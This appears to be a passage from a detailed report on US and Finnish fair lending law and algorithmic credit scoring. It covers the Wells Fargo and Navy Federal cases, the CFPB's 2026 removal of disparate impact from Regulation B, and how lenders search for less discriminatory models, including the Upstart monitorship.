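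In August 2025 Judge James Donato refused to let the redlining case against Wells Fargo proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs had relied on disparate impact to show that everyone in the class shared the same legal question, but he wrote that they had "no evidence of how the CORE/ECS system might have caused racial disparities" (quoted in National Mortgage News, *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*). ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that he did not treat complexity alone as a barrier, but wanted a good explanation of the common source of discrimination when a decision could involve up to 14,000 rules.

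The plaintiffs had narrowed their classes to applicants whom outside underwriting software or Wells Fargo's own score had approved before the bank refused them. This helped show that the applicants were creditworthy, but it made the cause of the refusals harder to establish. If the bank's own score had approved an applicant, a low score couldn't explain the refusal, so the cause had to be another rule or an underwriter's judgment.

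The plaintiffs' lawyer said the ruling didn't change the regression results. The ruling didn't decide whether the bank had discriminated, and the eight plaintiffs kept their individual claims. The denial is the latest entry in Law360's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*, a running list of news about the case.

### The case over Navy Federal's underwriting

The suit against Navy Federal Credit Union has gone better for borrowers so far, partly because it is at an earlier stage. In December 2023 CNN reported that the credit union had approved more than 75 percent of white applicants and fewer than 50 percent of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans in 2022, so the ratio of Black to white approval rates was below 0.67. Nine borrowers sued, using federal mortgage data to argue that a semi-automated underwriting algorithm had caused such gaps.

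In May 2024 Judge Leonie Brinkema dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the borrowers hadn't alleged facts suggesting intent. She let them pursue disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2024), but not as a class.

On February 9, 2026, a Fourth Circuit panel partly reversed her decision. ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026) reports that all three judges agreed the borrowers could not seek damages as a class, because they had applied for different products in different states, with different results. But two judges thought it was too early to reject a class seeking only a court order to change the credit union's practices. The complaint alleged that one algorithm was used for everyone, which could give the class a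 shared question. Judge Julius Richardson dissented on that point. He thought the allegations about the algorithm were vague and noted that the gaps differed between loan products and minority groups.

The rulings on the two lenders can be reconciled. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether the borrowers' complaint plausibly raised a shared question, while Judge Donato had expert evidence and found that it did not explain what caused the gap. The Navy Federal borrowers may also struggle to explain the cause once they can examine the algorithm.

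In its *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026), Navy Federal asked the Supreme Court to give it until June 9 to seek review and described itself as the country's leading lender to Black borrowers. That claim and the approval gap could both be true, since a lender can make many loans to a group while refusing a large share of the group's applicants.

Neither case has produced a ruling on whether a lender's fairness test was adequate, and no other US court appears to have made one. No judge has decided whether an AIR of 0.90 satisfies the law, whether Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is accurate enough for an automated model, or how much a record of passed tests should help a lender. Settlements, such as the one Massachusetts reached with the student lender Earnest in 2025, leave these questions open because they end a dispute without a judge ruling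 on it.

### A Finnish case about inputs

In 2018, a Finnish tribunal found that the credit company Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against an applicant, without relying on a gap in approval rates. The company had refused the man credit to buy building materials online without looking at his income or his own payment history. Its scoring system gave points for age, sex, native language and place of residence, based on how often people in each category had payment problems. The man was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in the countryside. With the same finances, he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, because both groups scored higher.

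The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. It ordered the company to stop and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company had argued that its statistics were sound, but the tribunal objected to judging a person by the records of other people in the same categories.

Lenders in the United States would call this disparate treatment, and the usual approval test would probably have missed it. That test treats women as the protected group, and the Swedish speakers were a small minority. Both groups scored higher than the groups a lender would compare them with, so both approval ratios would tend to be above 1. A review of the score's inputs would have immediately shown that it penalized a man because of his sex.

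### Why the CFPB says the credit statute requires intent

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. It also required agencies to review pending cases that relied on such liability. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, with its reasons for the change.

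The main argument is about wording. The job discrimination law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court relied on those phrases because they describe effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB reads that as banning only intentional discrimination.

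The biggest problem for this argument is that the Fair Housing Act's lending section doesn't mention effects either. It forbids discrimination "because of" race in making a loan available, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation, and that the text around the lending section supports such claims. A nearby exemption lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the statute banned only intentional discrimination. The CFPB finds no similar support in the credit statute, whose exemptions protect lenders that openly consider traits such as age.

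The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" refers to effects. Other critics of the proposed rule pointed out that the statute tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the punitive damages wording may distinguish between degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

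The critics' best evidence is from 1976, when Congress added race to the Act. A Senate committee wrote in its report that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the rule object that committee reports aren't law, and that this one came two years after Congress wrote the ban. The timing objection is weak because, according to the CFPB's own history of the statute, Congress reenacted the whole Act in 1976. The other objection is stronger, especially before the present Supreme Court, which gives the words of a statute far more weight than legislators' statements about them.

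Court decisions don't settle whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB counts two appeals courts that found it does, one in a ruling the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds, and two that assumed so without deciding. None of them analyzed the statute's wording closely. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from a consumer law organization that is helping to challenge the rule, relies more on fifty years of agreement among agencies under presidents of both parties. Commenters added that Congress had declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

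The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed. Opponents argued that intent is very hard to prove when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, told Bloomberg Government in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) that the change invited banks and technology firms to discriminate by race. The CFPB thinks that fear of liability burdens the developers of AI models and may keep lenders from adopting policies that would expand credit. It says that policy can't override the statute in any case.

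### What the rule changed for a lender's tests

The new rule still forbids a lender to use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, but only if someone designed or applied the factor intending to help or hurt a group. The proxy tests described earlier don't measure intent. If Relman Colfax's method found that a variable predicts default only because it tracks race, that finding alone wouldn't mean the lender had broken the revised regulation. But keeping the variable after learning this might be evidence of intent, which gives some lawyers a reason to prefer not to run the tests.

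Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate their applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule doesn't forbid this testing.

The CFPB's regulation also doesn't settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act means, because federal judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A rejected credit card applicant can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but will have to persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong. Even a judge who agreed might not award damages, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down. But the Act generally allows five years to sue, longer than a presidential term, so a lender that drops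 its tests now may have to explain its decisions to officials who read the statute differently.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026, together with BLDS, a statistics firm, and SolasAI, a software company. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes banks and other lenders as potential customers for both companies' analyses, so the companies have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test. Relman Colfax is among the law firms representing the plaintiffs.

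They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell will receive written arguments until January 12, 2027. Its lawyers expect the losing side to appeal and think the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Rouzer reported that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

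### Which claims survive

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over the home loans it covers. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its regulation on how to prove them. Repeal would leave *Inclusive Communities* in place, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the statute itself. But judges would have to rely on earlier cases such as *Maricopa* for the steps of proof, so the rules could vary more across the country.

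For other loans, much depends on where the borrower lives. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and some of those laws cover more groups than the federal one. But these laws don't always cover unintentional effects. New Jersey's new regulations, which mortgage bankers are challenging in court, explicitly apply disparate impact to lending. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) also lists Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states whose officials may continue to pursue such claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of their duties in a letter, and Maryland added discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

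If the applicant for the $10,000 personal loan from the beginning of this report lives in New Jersey, the lender can still face a disparate impact claim under state law. In a state without such a law, the claim depends on a court rejecting the CFPB's reading. If the money is for a new roof, the Fair Housing Act applies in every state. A national lender has to build separate models for these three applicants or use one model that meets the strictest of the rules.

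A borrower who can show that the lender intended to discriminate has more legal options. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still bans disparate treatment, and the federal civil rights laws dating from 1866 cover race discrimination in contracts and property. NCLC notes that the laws dating from 1866 don't cover unintended effects.

### When fixing a gap becomes discrimination

A lender can also break these statutes by the way it responds to a failed test. Lowering its cutoff for Black applicants, for example, would be disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who would otherwise go without it. But since July 2026, the revised regulation has barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs.

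Lawyers disagree about whether a more common practice is legal, in which a lender builds many models that never use race as an input, measures the approval gap each one produces, and deploys one with a narrower gap. For example, the lender with 10,000 applicants might have two models that predict repayment equally well and deploy the one with the narrower gap.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR |
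|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4,800 of 8,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.83 |
| Model B | 4,750 of 8,000 | 1,050 of 2,000 | 0.88 |

The lender chooses model B because of its AIR, and at least 50 white applicants whom model A would have approved are now refused. One view is that the lender refused them because of race, since race was the reason it chose the model. The other is that model B applies the same rule to everyone, so a Black applicant with the same finances would also be refused, and that nobody had a right to be judged by model A.

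Both sides cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters, then threw out the results because they would have left Black candidates without promotions and the city feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by 5 to 4. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it takes a race-conscious step like this. The city didn't have that evidence, because the exams were relevant to the job and nobody had shown that an equally good alternative existed. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone.

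Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that revising an algorithm after seeing its results by race could violate *Ricci*, so developers should build fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim disagreed the same year in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. She argued that the New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* had studied for and taken an exam, then lost the benefit of their results, while changing a model for future applicants takes nothing similar from anyone.

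Kim's distinction fits the way fairness controls work. When a model fails a quarterly test, the lender normally keeps the loans it has already approved and replaces the model for future applicants, who have not yet received decisions that the change could undo.

The CFPB sees a much broader danger, arguing that the threat of disparate impact suits pushes lenders to examine outcomes by race and then change them, which may amount to the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids. It relies partly on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based admissions at Harvard and on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which described disparate impact law as putting "a racial thumb on the scales". Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender doing this. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because a lender has no fixed number of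 places and can approve every creditworthy applicant.

That reply is only partly right. A lender can approve more loans, but if it keeps the number of approvals constant, as in the table, some applicants gain approval and others lose it. Whether those losses are unlawful is still unsettled. The wording of *Inclusive Communities* favors the lender, since the Court said that being aware of race while using race-neutral tools doesn't invalidate a policy. The Fourth Circuit took a similar approach in 2023, upholding a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions rules although the school board had wanted a more diverse student body. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting.

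The 2026 rule may have made race-conscious steps riskier for lenders outside housing. Under *Ricci*, an employer could defend such a step with strong evidence that it faced disparate impact liability. If the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't impose disparate impact liability, a credit card lender can't use that defense under the Act. A state law that does impose it may not help, because state law can't excuse a violation of federal law. A mortgage lender is in a better position because the Fair Housing Act still imposes disparate impact liability.

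Many lenders keep demographic data away from their modelers. A lender can also record that a new model met the same accuracy standard as the old one, which shows that the lender gave nobody credit because of race. But its records of the gaps it measured, the alternatives it considered and its reason for choosing one could help a Black applicant show that it passed over a fairer model, or a white applicant show that race decided which model it chose.

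## What must a lender do when the test fails?

A lender whose model fails a fairness test can usually keep using it while searching for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the business about as well but has a smaller gap between groups. The lender should switch if it finds one. Otherwise, it normally keeps the original and writes a memo for regulators. Black and colleagues' interviewees described memos that list the model's inputs, its accuracy, the test results, and any workable alternatives, along with why the lender rejected them.

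No federal statute requires lenders to search for a less discriminatory alternative. In a lawsuit, the borrower has to show that one existed. But borrowers don't have the lender's model or data, so regulators pressed lenders to search. Relman Colfax quotes Patrice Ficklin of the CFPB's fair lending office, who called rigorous searches "a critical component" of compliance. That pressure has eased since several agencies stopped examining for disparate impact, but a mortgage lender, or any lender in a state like New Jersey, could still lose a case over an alternative it never looked for.

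### How lenders look for a fairer model

Most of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study use a method called drop-one. They remove one input, retrain the model, measure the gap and the accuracy, then put the input back and repeat with the next. The method takes few resources and is easy to explain to an examiner. It works poorly when inputs overlap, as in a hypothetical model that uses both the age of an applicant's oldest account and the average age of all their accounts.

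| Inputs removed | AIR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.84 |
| Average age of accounts | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.89 |

When two inputs carry similar information, the model can use one if the other is removed, so a lender that removes them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Testing every combination isn't practical, because a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion of them. Lenders with better tools use optimization software to decide which combinations to try.

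A lender can also swap an input for another that predicts repayment about as well. The OCC's withdrawn 1997 guidance on credit scoring described replacing a variable with a "comparably predictive" one. For example, a lender might try a year of bank balances in place of the length of an applicant's credit history.

Retuning keeps a model's inputs the same and changes the settings its developer chooses before training, such as the number of decision trees and how many questions each tree may ask. Two models with different settings can be almost equally accurate overall and still approve different people. Some of Black and colleagues' interviewees described lenders that train thousands of versions, varying both inputs and settings, and then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the original's. The software uses race data only to score the finished versions. One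 engineer's legal department accepted this as enough separation between race and the model.

Adversarial debiasing uses group data during training. A second model predicts each applicant's group from the lending model's score, and training penalizes the lending model when those predictions are accurate.

```
ordinary training:      minimize  prediction error
adversarial debiasing:  minimize  prediction error + w × G

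G = how well a second model can guess an applicant's group
    from the lending model's score
w = how much weight the lender gives to narrowing the gap
```

If Black and white applicants' scores have the same distribution, the second model can do no better than chance at telling the groups apart, and any cutoff will approve both groups at the same rate. When w is zero, the lender gets its ordinary model. As the lender raises w, the gap between the groups narrows and the prediction error usually grows.

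An engineer who had used a method of this kind told Black and colleagues that it was far more effective than drop-one. Most lenders avoid such methods because their lawyers worry that training a model with race labels is disparate treatment, even if the finished model never receives an applicant's race. Black and colleagues disagree with the lawyers. A former regulator said that companies generally go no further than dropping or changing variables, which several engineers considered useless for complex models.

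### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of a search is about Upstart's lending model. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with two of its critics, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to have Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and Bernard Siskin of BLDS, the statistics firm that is now suing over the CFPB's rule. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

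In the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the monitor's costs up to $1.75 million, regardless of the findings, and to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two organizations promised not to sue Upstart over its platform while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and regain their right to sue, but they couldn't ask a court to make Upstart comply.

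Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and began grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial minority group, so that the average for these colleges equaled the average for all others. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10 percent more than the average for the group, the college would count as 10 percent above average overall.

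The monitor's tests found no input that seemed to act as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Age was the hardest to rule out because some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older. This is common in credit models, since many credit factors measure lengths of time. Relman Colfax found no evidence that this link to age was the main reason the inputs predicted repayment, but it recommended capping some of them more tightly. For instance, a lender might treat every account older than 120 months as 120 months old, so that the model can't distinguish a borrower of 45 from one of 70 by the age of their oldest account.

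Upstart's adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants was nevertheless below 0.90 in data from the first and third quarters of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The exact ratios are unknown because the agreement kept Upstart's specific test results out of the public reports. Relman Colfax said that credit models often have a gap of this size for at least one group, but its method still required a search for a less discriminatory model.

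### Model 2 and Model 4

The monitor's team used optimization software to try many combinations of Upstart's inputs, and retuned the model's settings. It then had to decide how much less accurate an alternative model could be and still be acceptable. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers defaults and early repayments, since investors earn less interest when a borrower repays early.

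Like most developers, Upstart tests a model on several slices of its data and averages the errors. Other slices would give a slightly different average. Relman Colfax estimated the standard error of the average at 10 points, which means that the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68 percent of the time and within 20 points about 95 percent of the time. The firm called the 10-point range the uncertainty interval. It thought an alternative model whose average error fell inside that range would probably serve Upstart's business needs as well as the baseline model, the one in use.

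Most of the candidates were too inaccurate or no fairer. Two remained of interest.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Inside the 10-point band | Yes | No |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Partners' expected yearly return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |
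| AIR of at least 0.90 for every group | Probably not | Yes |

Relman Colfax reported that Model 2 raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, but it credited only Model 4 with bringing every group to 0.90, so Model 2 would probably have failed the same test that started the search. Relman Colfax still favored Model 2 because its method requires a lender to take whatever statistically significant improvement it can get without a meaningful loss of performance, whether or not the result reaches the pass mark.

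On profit, Upstart's interests differ from those of its partners, the banks and investors that fund the loans. Upstart earns a fee for each loan a borrower accepts, so both alternatives would have raised its direct revenue. The partners would have borne the loss, and Upstart might have suffered later if they had invested elsewhere.

Those losses are also uncertain, because the calculation assumed that the baseline model's predictions were exact. In fact, when the monitor compared predictions with what borrowers had done in 2017 and early 2018, the baseline and both alternatives had predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 came closest. The calculation also left out the profit from people whom the baseline would have wrongly refused.

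A separate check covered only defaults, using borrowers from 2013 to 2021. Model 2 was as good as the baseline at identifying defaulters in every range of risk, which suggests that much of its extra error came from predicting early repayment. Those errors matter to an investor but do not harm the borrower. Model 4 missed more defaulters, though it was also less likely to label a good payer as a defaulter.

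Model 4 did more for Black applicants but had larger drawbacks. Disparate impact law offers little guidance on whether such a tradeoff is worthwhile, because the legal test is whether the alternative serves the lender's need. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this test with the federal ban on unfair business practices, under which a regulator weighs the injury to consumers against the benefits of the practice. The CFPB tried to bring discrimination under that ban in its examination manual, but a federal court threw out the change in 2023.

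### Would the difference in accuracy have lasted?

A model's error on old loans may not predict its error on new ones. To check, Relman Colfax trained a baseline model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018 and compared them on two sets of borrowers.

| Loans used for the comparison | Alternative's error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Same period as the training data | 8.9 points worse |
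| First quarter of 2019 | 0.4 points worse |

When the team split the 2019 loans into five parts, the alternative beat the baseline on two of them. Relman Colfax took this as support for treating small differences in the error score as unimportant.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The team couldn't rerun Upstart's full model on the older data, so it used a single simpler model for both versions. It also used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, and that data included the loans in the later comparison. Relman Colfax said it couldn't tell which way this had skewed the result, but using data from the test period seems more likely to have helped the alternative than hurt it. All the loans came from people Upstart had approved, and the later set covers just one quarter.

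The monitor did not recommend Model 2 because Upstart replaced its baseline model before the analysis was complete. For the same reason, it skipped its check of whether Model 2 would have predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others. It instead recommended that Upstart use the method on its current model and on future updates.

### Why the two sides couldn't agree

Upstart accepted most of the method. It improved the tests it ran before every model update, adopted the 0.90 threshold and agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group fell below it. But it refused to accept a less accurate model merely because the model fell inside the uncertainty band.

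Upstart compares two models by testing them on the same slices of data and looking at the difference on each slice. The invented results below match Relman Colfax's figures of a 10-point standard error and a 4.8-point gap.

| Slice | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 535 | 5 |
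| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The baseline's error ranges from 470 to 530 across slices, so the alternative's average of 504.8 is well within the baseline's normal range. Under Relman Colfax's approach, the alternative is good enough. But it is worse than the baseline on every slice by nearly the same amount, so the standard error of the difference is only about 0.4 points. Under Upstart's approach, the alternative is clearly less accurate.

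Both calculations are right. Upstart's tests whether there is a loss in accuracy, and Relman Colfax's compares the size of that loss with the uncertainty Upstart already accepts whenever it deploys a model. Relman Colfax argued that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice. Upstart argued that it can't accept even small losses, because its business depends on investors who are very sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

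The weakness in Relman Colfax's argument is that a difficult slice of data or a bad year raises both models' error together, so the uncertainty doesn't cancel the 4.8-point difference between them. The width of the band also depends on how the lender tests. Upstart normally uses at least 15 results instead of five, which would shrink the band to about 5 points. Relman Colfax thought that band was too narrow because the 15 results overlap, though Model 2 would still have fit just inside it. A lender with more data would have a narrower band and so less room to choose a fairer model, which is hard to justify as a rule about discrimination.

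A more serious problem with Upstart's position is that a fairer model will usually score at least slightly worse than the baseline, which its developers optimized for the error score. Relman Colfax warned that if any measurable loss rules out an alternative, lenders will rarely if ever adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach can still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor didn't verify that claim.

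Upstart typically wants a new model to beat the current one by at least 1 point before it will update. That might justify accepting a fairer model that performs up to 1 point worse, but 4.8 points is far more than that.

The final report, in March 2024, recorded the impasse. Upstart had developed its own version of adversarial debiasing but, citing operating costs, planned to use it to narrow approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80. It would generally use an older method for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax recommended the newer method for every ratio below 0.90. Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program that would lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract, at lenders that chose to take part. The monitor and the two organizations declined to endorse the program but took no position on its merits.

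### How much accuracy other lenders give up

Many lenders measure accuracy with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which shows how well a score separates defaulters from good payers. At each possible cutoff, the lender subtracts the share of good payers it would refuse from the share of defaulters it would refuse. The KS is the largest of these differences. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the lender refused 60 percent of group A's defaulters and 10 percent of its good payers, for a KS of 0.50.

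Relman Colfax reports that some institutions accept an alternative model as long as its KS falls by no more than a set amount, such as 5 percent. With a baseline of 0.50, that would allow a KS as low as 0.475. An interviewee in Black and colleagues' study described modelers who started from a KS of 0.50, had alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40, and rejected all three. With a 5 percent tolerance, the lender could have chosen either of the first two. A former regulator said several companies allowed no drop and defended this as protecting their profits.

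Lenders also disagree about what to measure. Some use accuracy, some forecast dollar losses, and some use the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer. One interviewee said modelers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Compliance staff and the people responsible for model performance often had to settle the limit case by case, and another interviewee said these talks involved a lot of conflict.

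Compliance staff have a good argument for a fairer but less accurate model when the lender tolerates similar losses elsewhere. Models get less accurate as the economy and the applicants change, and a lender may let performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before it retrains. It is hard to see why a lender that accepts this loss should reject the same loss when it narrows a racial gap. Relman Colfax thinks a court might find the inconsistency hard to excuse. The lender's best answer is that the two losses add up, because a fairer model that starts 5 percent behind will also get worse with time and could end up 10 percent behind where the original began.

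The law gives no number for how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform before a lender has to adopt it. Before the CFPB's 2026 change, the official commentary on Regulation B said that a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) collects other versions of the standard. Examination procedures shared by several agencies variously called for an alternative that is "equally effective" or only "approximately equally effective". The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggested that lenders might have to bear some minimal costs.

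The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has changed its position more than once. In 2013 it rejected the "equally effective" standard as too strict for housing. In a 2020 rule, which a court blocked before it took effect, HUD said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that some increase in cost doesn't disqualify an alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2020 and 2023 statements.

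The CFPB's cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, which concerned dealer markups like those at Ally, also suggest that a lender may have to give up some revenue. The CFPB named three alternative policies that each company could adopt, and all of them would have reduced its interest revenue. But the CFPB imposed them as remedies after finding discrimination, which isn't the same as a court ruling that a lender with an accurate model must give up some profit. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on a comparison like the one at Upstart.

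### Is a gap ever unavoidable?

Lenders sometimes say that an accurate model must produce a gap between groups, because the groups repay at different rates. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when this is true. It scores a lender's decisions by the share of good payers approved, minus a penalty for the defaulters approved.

```
U  = (share of good payers approved) - k × (share of defaulters approved)

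U* = 1 - min( nA / good , k × nB / bad ) × (rA - rB)

nA, nB    = applicants in each group
rA, rB    = share of each group who would repay (rA is higher)
good, bad = good payers and defaulters in both groups together
k         = how heavily defaults count
```

Under their theorem, decisions with equal approval rates can match the lender's score if and only if the lender's U is no higher than U*.

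Groups A and B show where the formula comes from. Together they have 1,500 good payers (800 in group A and 700 in group B) and 500 defaulters. Let k be 1, which here means that a default costs the lender three times what a good loan earns. A lender that could predict every outcome perfectly would approve exactly the 1,500 good payers and get the maximum score of 1, with a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

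To close the gap, that lender could refuse 100 of group A's good payers, which would lower its score by 100/1,500, or about 0.07. Or it could approve 100 of group B's defaulters, which would lower the score by 100/500, or 0.20. The first option lowers the score less and leaves 0.93, which is U*. Any lender that scores below 0.93 is doing worse than a set of decisions with no gap.

The lender in the example approved 1,260 of the 1,500 good payers and 140 of the 500 defaulters, so it scored 0.84 − 0.28 = 0.56. Real lenders also make many mistakes, so they can rarely claim that a fairer model of equal quality is mathematically impossible. Even a lender that scored 0.97 would have some room to be fairer. It could get the same score with a gap of 5.5 points by refusing every defaulter and only 45 good payers, all from group A.

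The theorem doesn't help anyone find such a model. The ideal decisions rely on knowing who will repay, which no lender does, and on picking people to refuse by their group, which the law forbids. Laufer and colleagues are careful to say that a fairer alternative may exist on paper and still be out of reach for any reasonable model. (It may also be unattractive, since here it closes the gap by turning down good payers and gives group B no extra loans.)

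### What counts as an alternative

A borrower's expert might come to court with a model that is more accurate than the lender's on past loans and has a smaller gap among recent applicants. This would not be proof of a better model, because Laufer and colleagues show that anyone can produce one like it. For people in the lender's old records, a rule could approve exactly those who repaid, and for recent applicants, it could approve everyone. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap on the new data, but it would be useless for deciding on the next application.

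No court would accept that rule, but there is no sharp line between it and a flexible model that has partly memorized its data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its expected performance on people who weren't in its training data. It must be reasonably projected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. Comparing two models of the same type on data that wasn't used to build either one may be enough, but if one is a simple scorecard and the other a large neural network, a court would also have to judge how likely the neural network is to have overfit.

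Their definition wouldn't have settled the argument at Upstart. It requires the alternative model to be at least as accurate as the original, which favors Upstart. But it refers to accuracy in future use, where the monitor believed the two models would perform about equally well.

Two models may look identical when a lender chooses between them, but a year of applications may then show that the rejected one would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think it is better to judge whether the lender did something wrong by the data it had when it chose, and to use the newer data to decide which model it should use from now on.

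### When to stop looking

A lender can always train one more model, and critics of the search duty complain that nobody has said when to stop. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even for a lender with full knowledge of its applicants. But they also show that, with the same knowledge, a lender could efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes, so intractability is a weak excuse for not searching. An exact search can work for simple scoring formulas that add up weighted inputs. Laufer and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun that looks for the formula with the smallest gap on a fixed dataset, while limiting how often the formula refuses good payers and approves defaulters.

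Laufer and colleagues also tested a much cruder method on two public datasets. They retrained the same type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the data and kept the version with the smallest gap. On adult income data, the selected random forest was slightly more accurate than the average version on new data, and its gap was about 1 percentage point smaller. For a single decision tree, the gap shrank by 4.5 points. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no reliable improvement.

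The version with the smallest gap during the search often wasn't the best one on new data. For the random forest, it was the best of the 100 only 37 percent of the time. A lender that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating that as evidence of bad faith.

Hays and colleagues offer a way to decide when further retraining isn't worthwhile. The expected benefit of one more model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. A lender can't know either number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, with 95 percent confidence, the chance of a new best is at most:

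```
1 - ( (t - 1)/0.05 + 1 ) ^ ( -1/(t - 1) )

t = 60:      at most 11.3%
t = 1,000:   at most 1.0%
```

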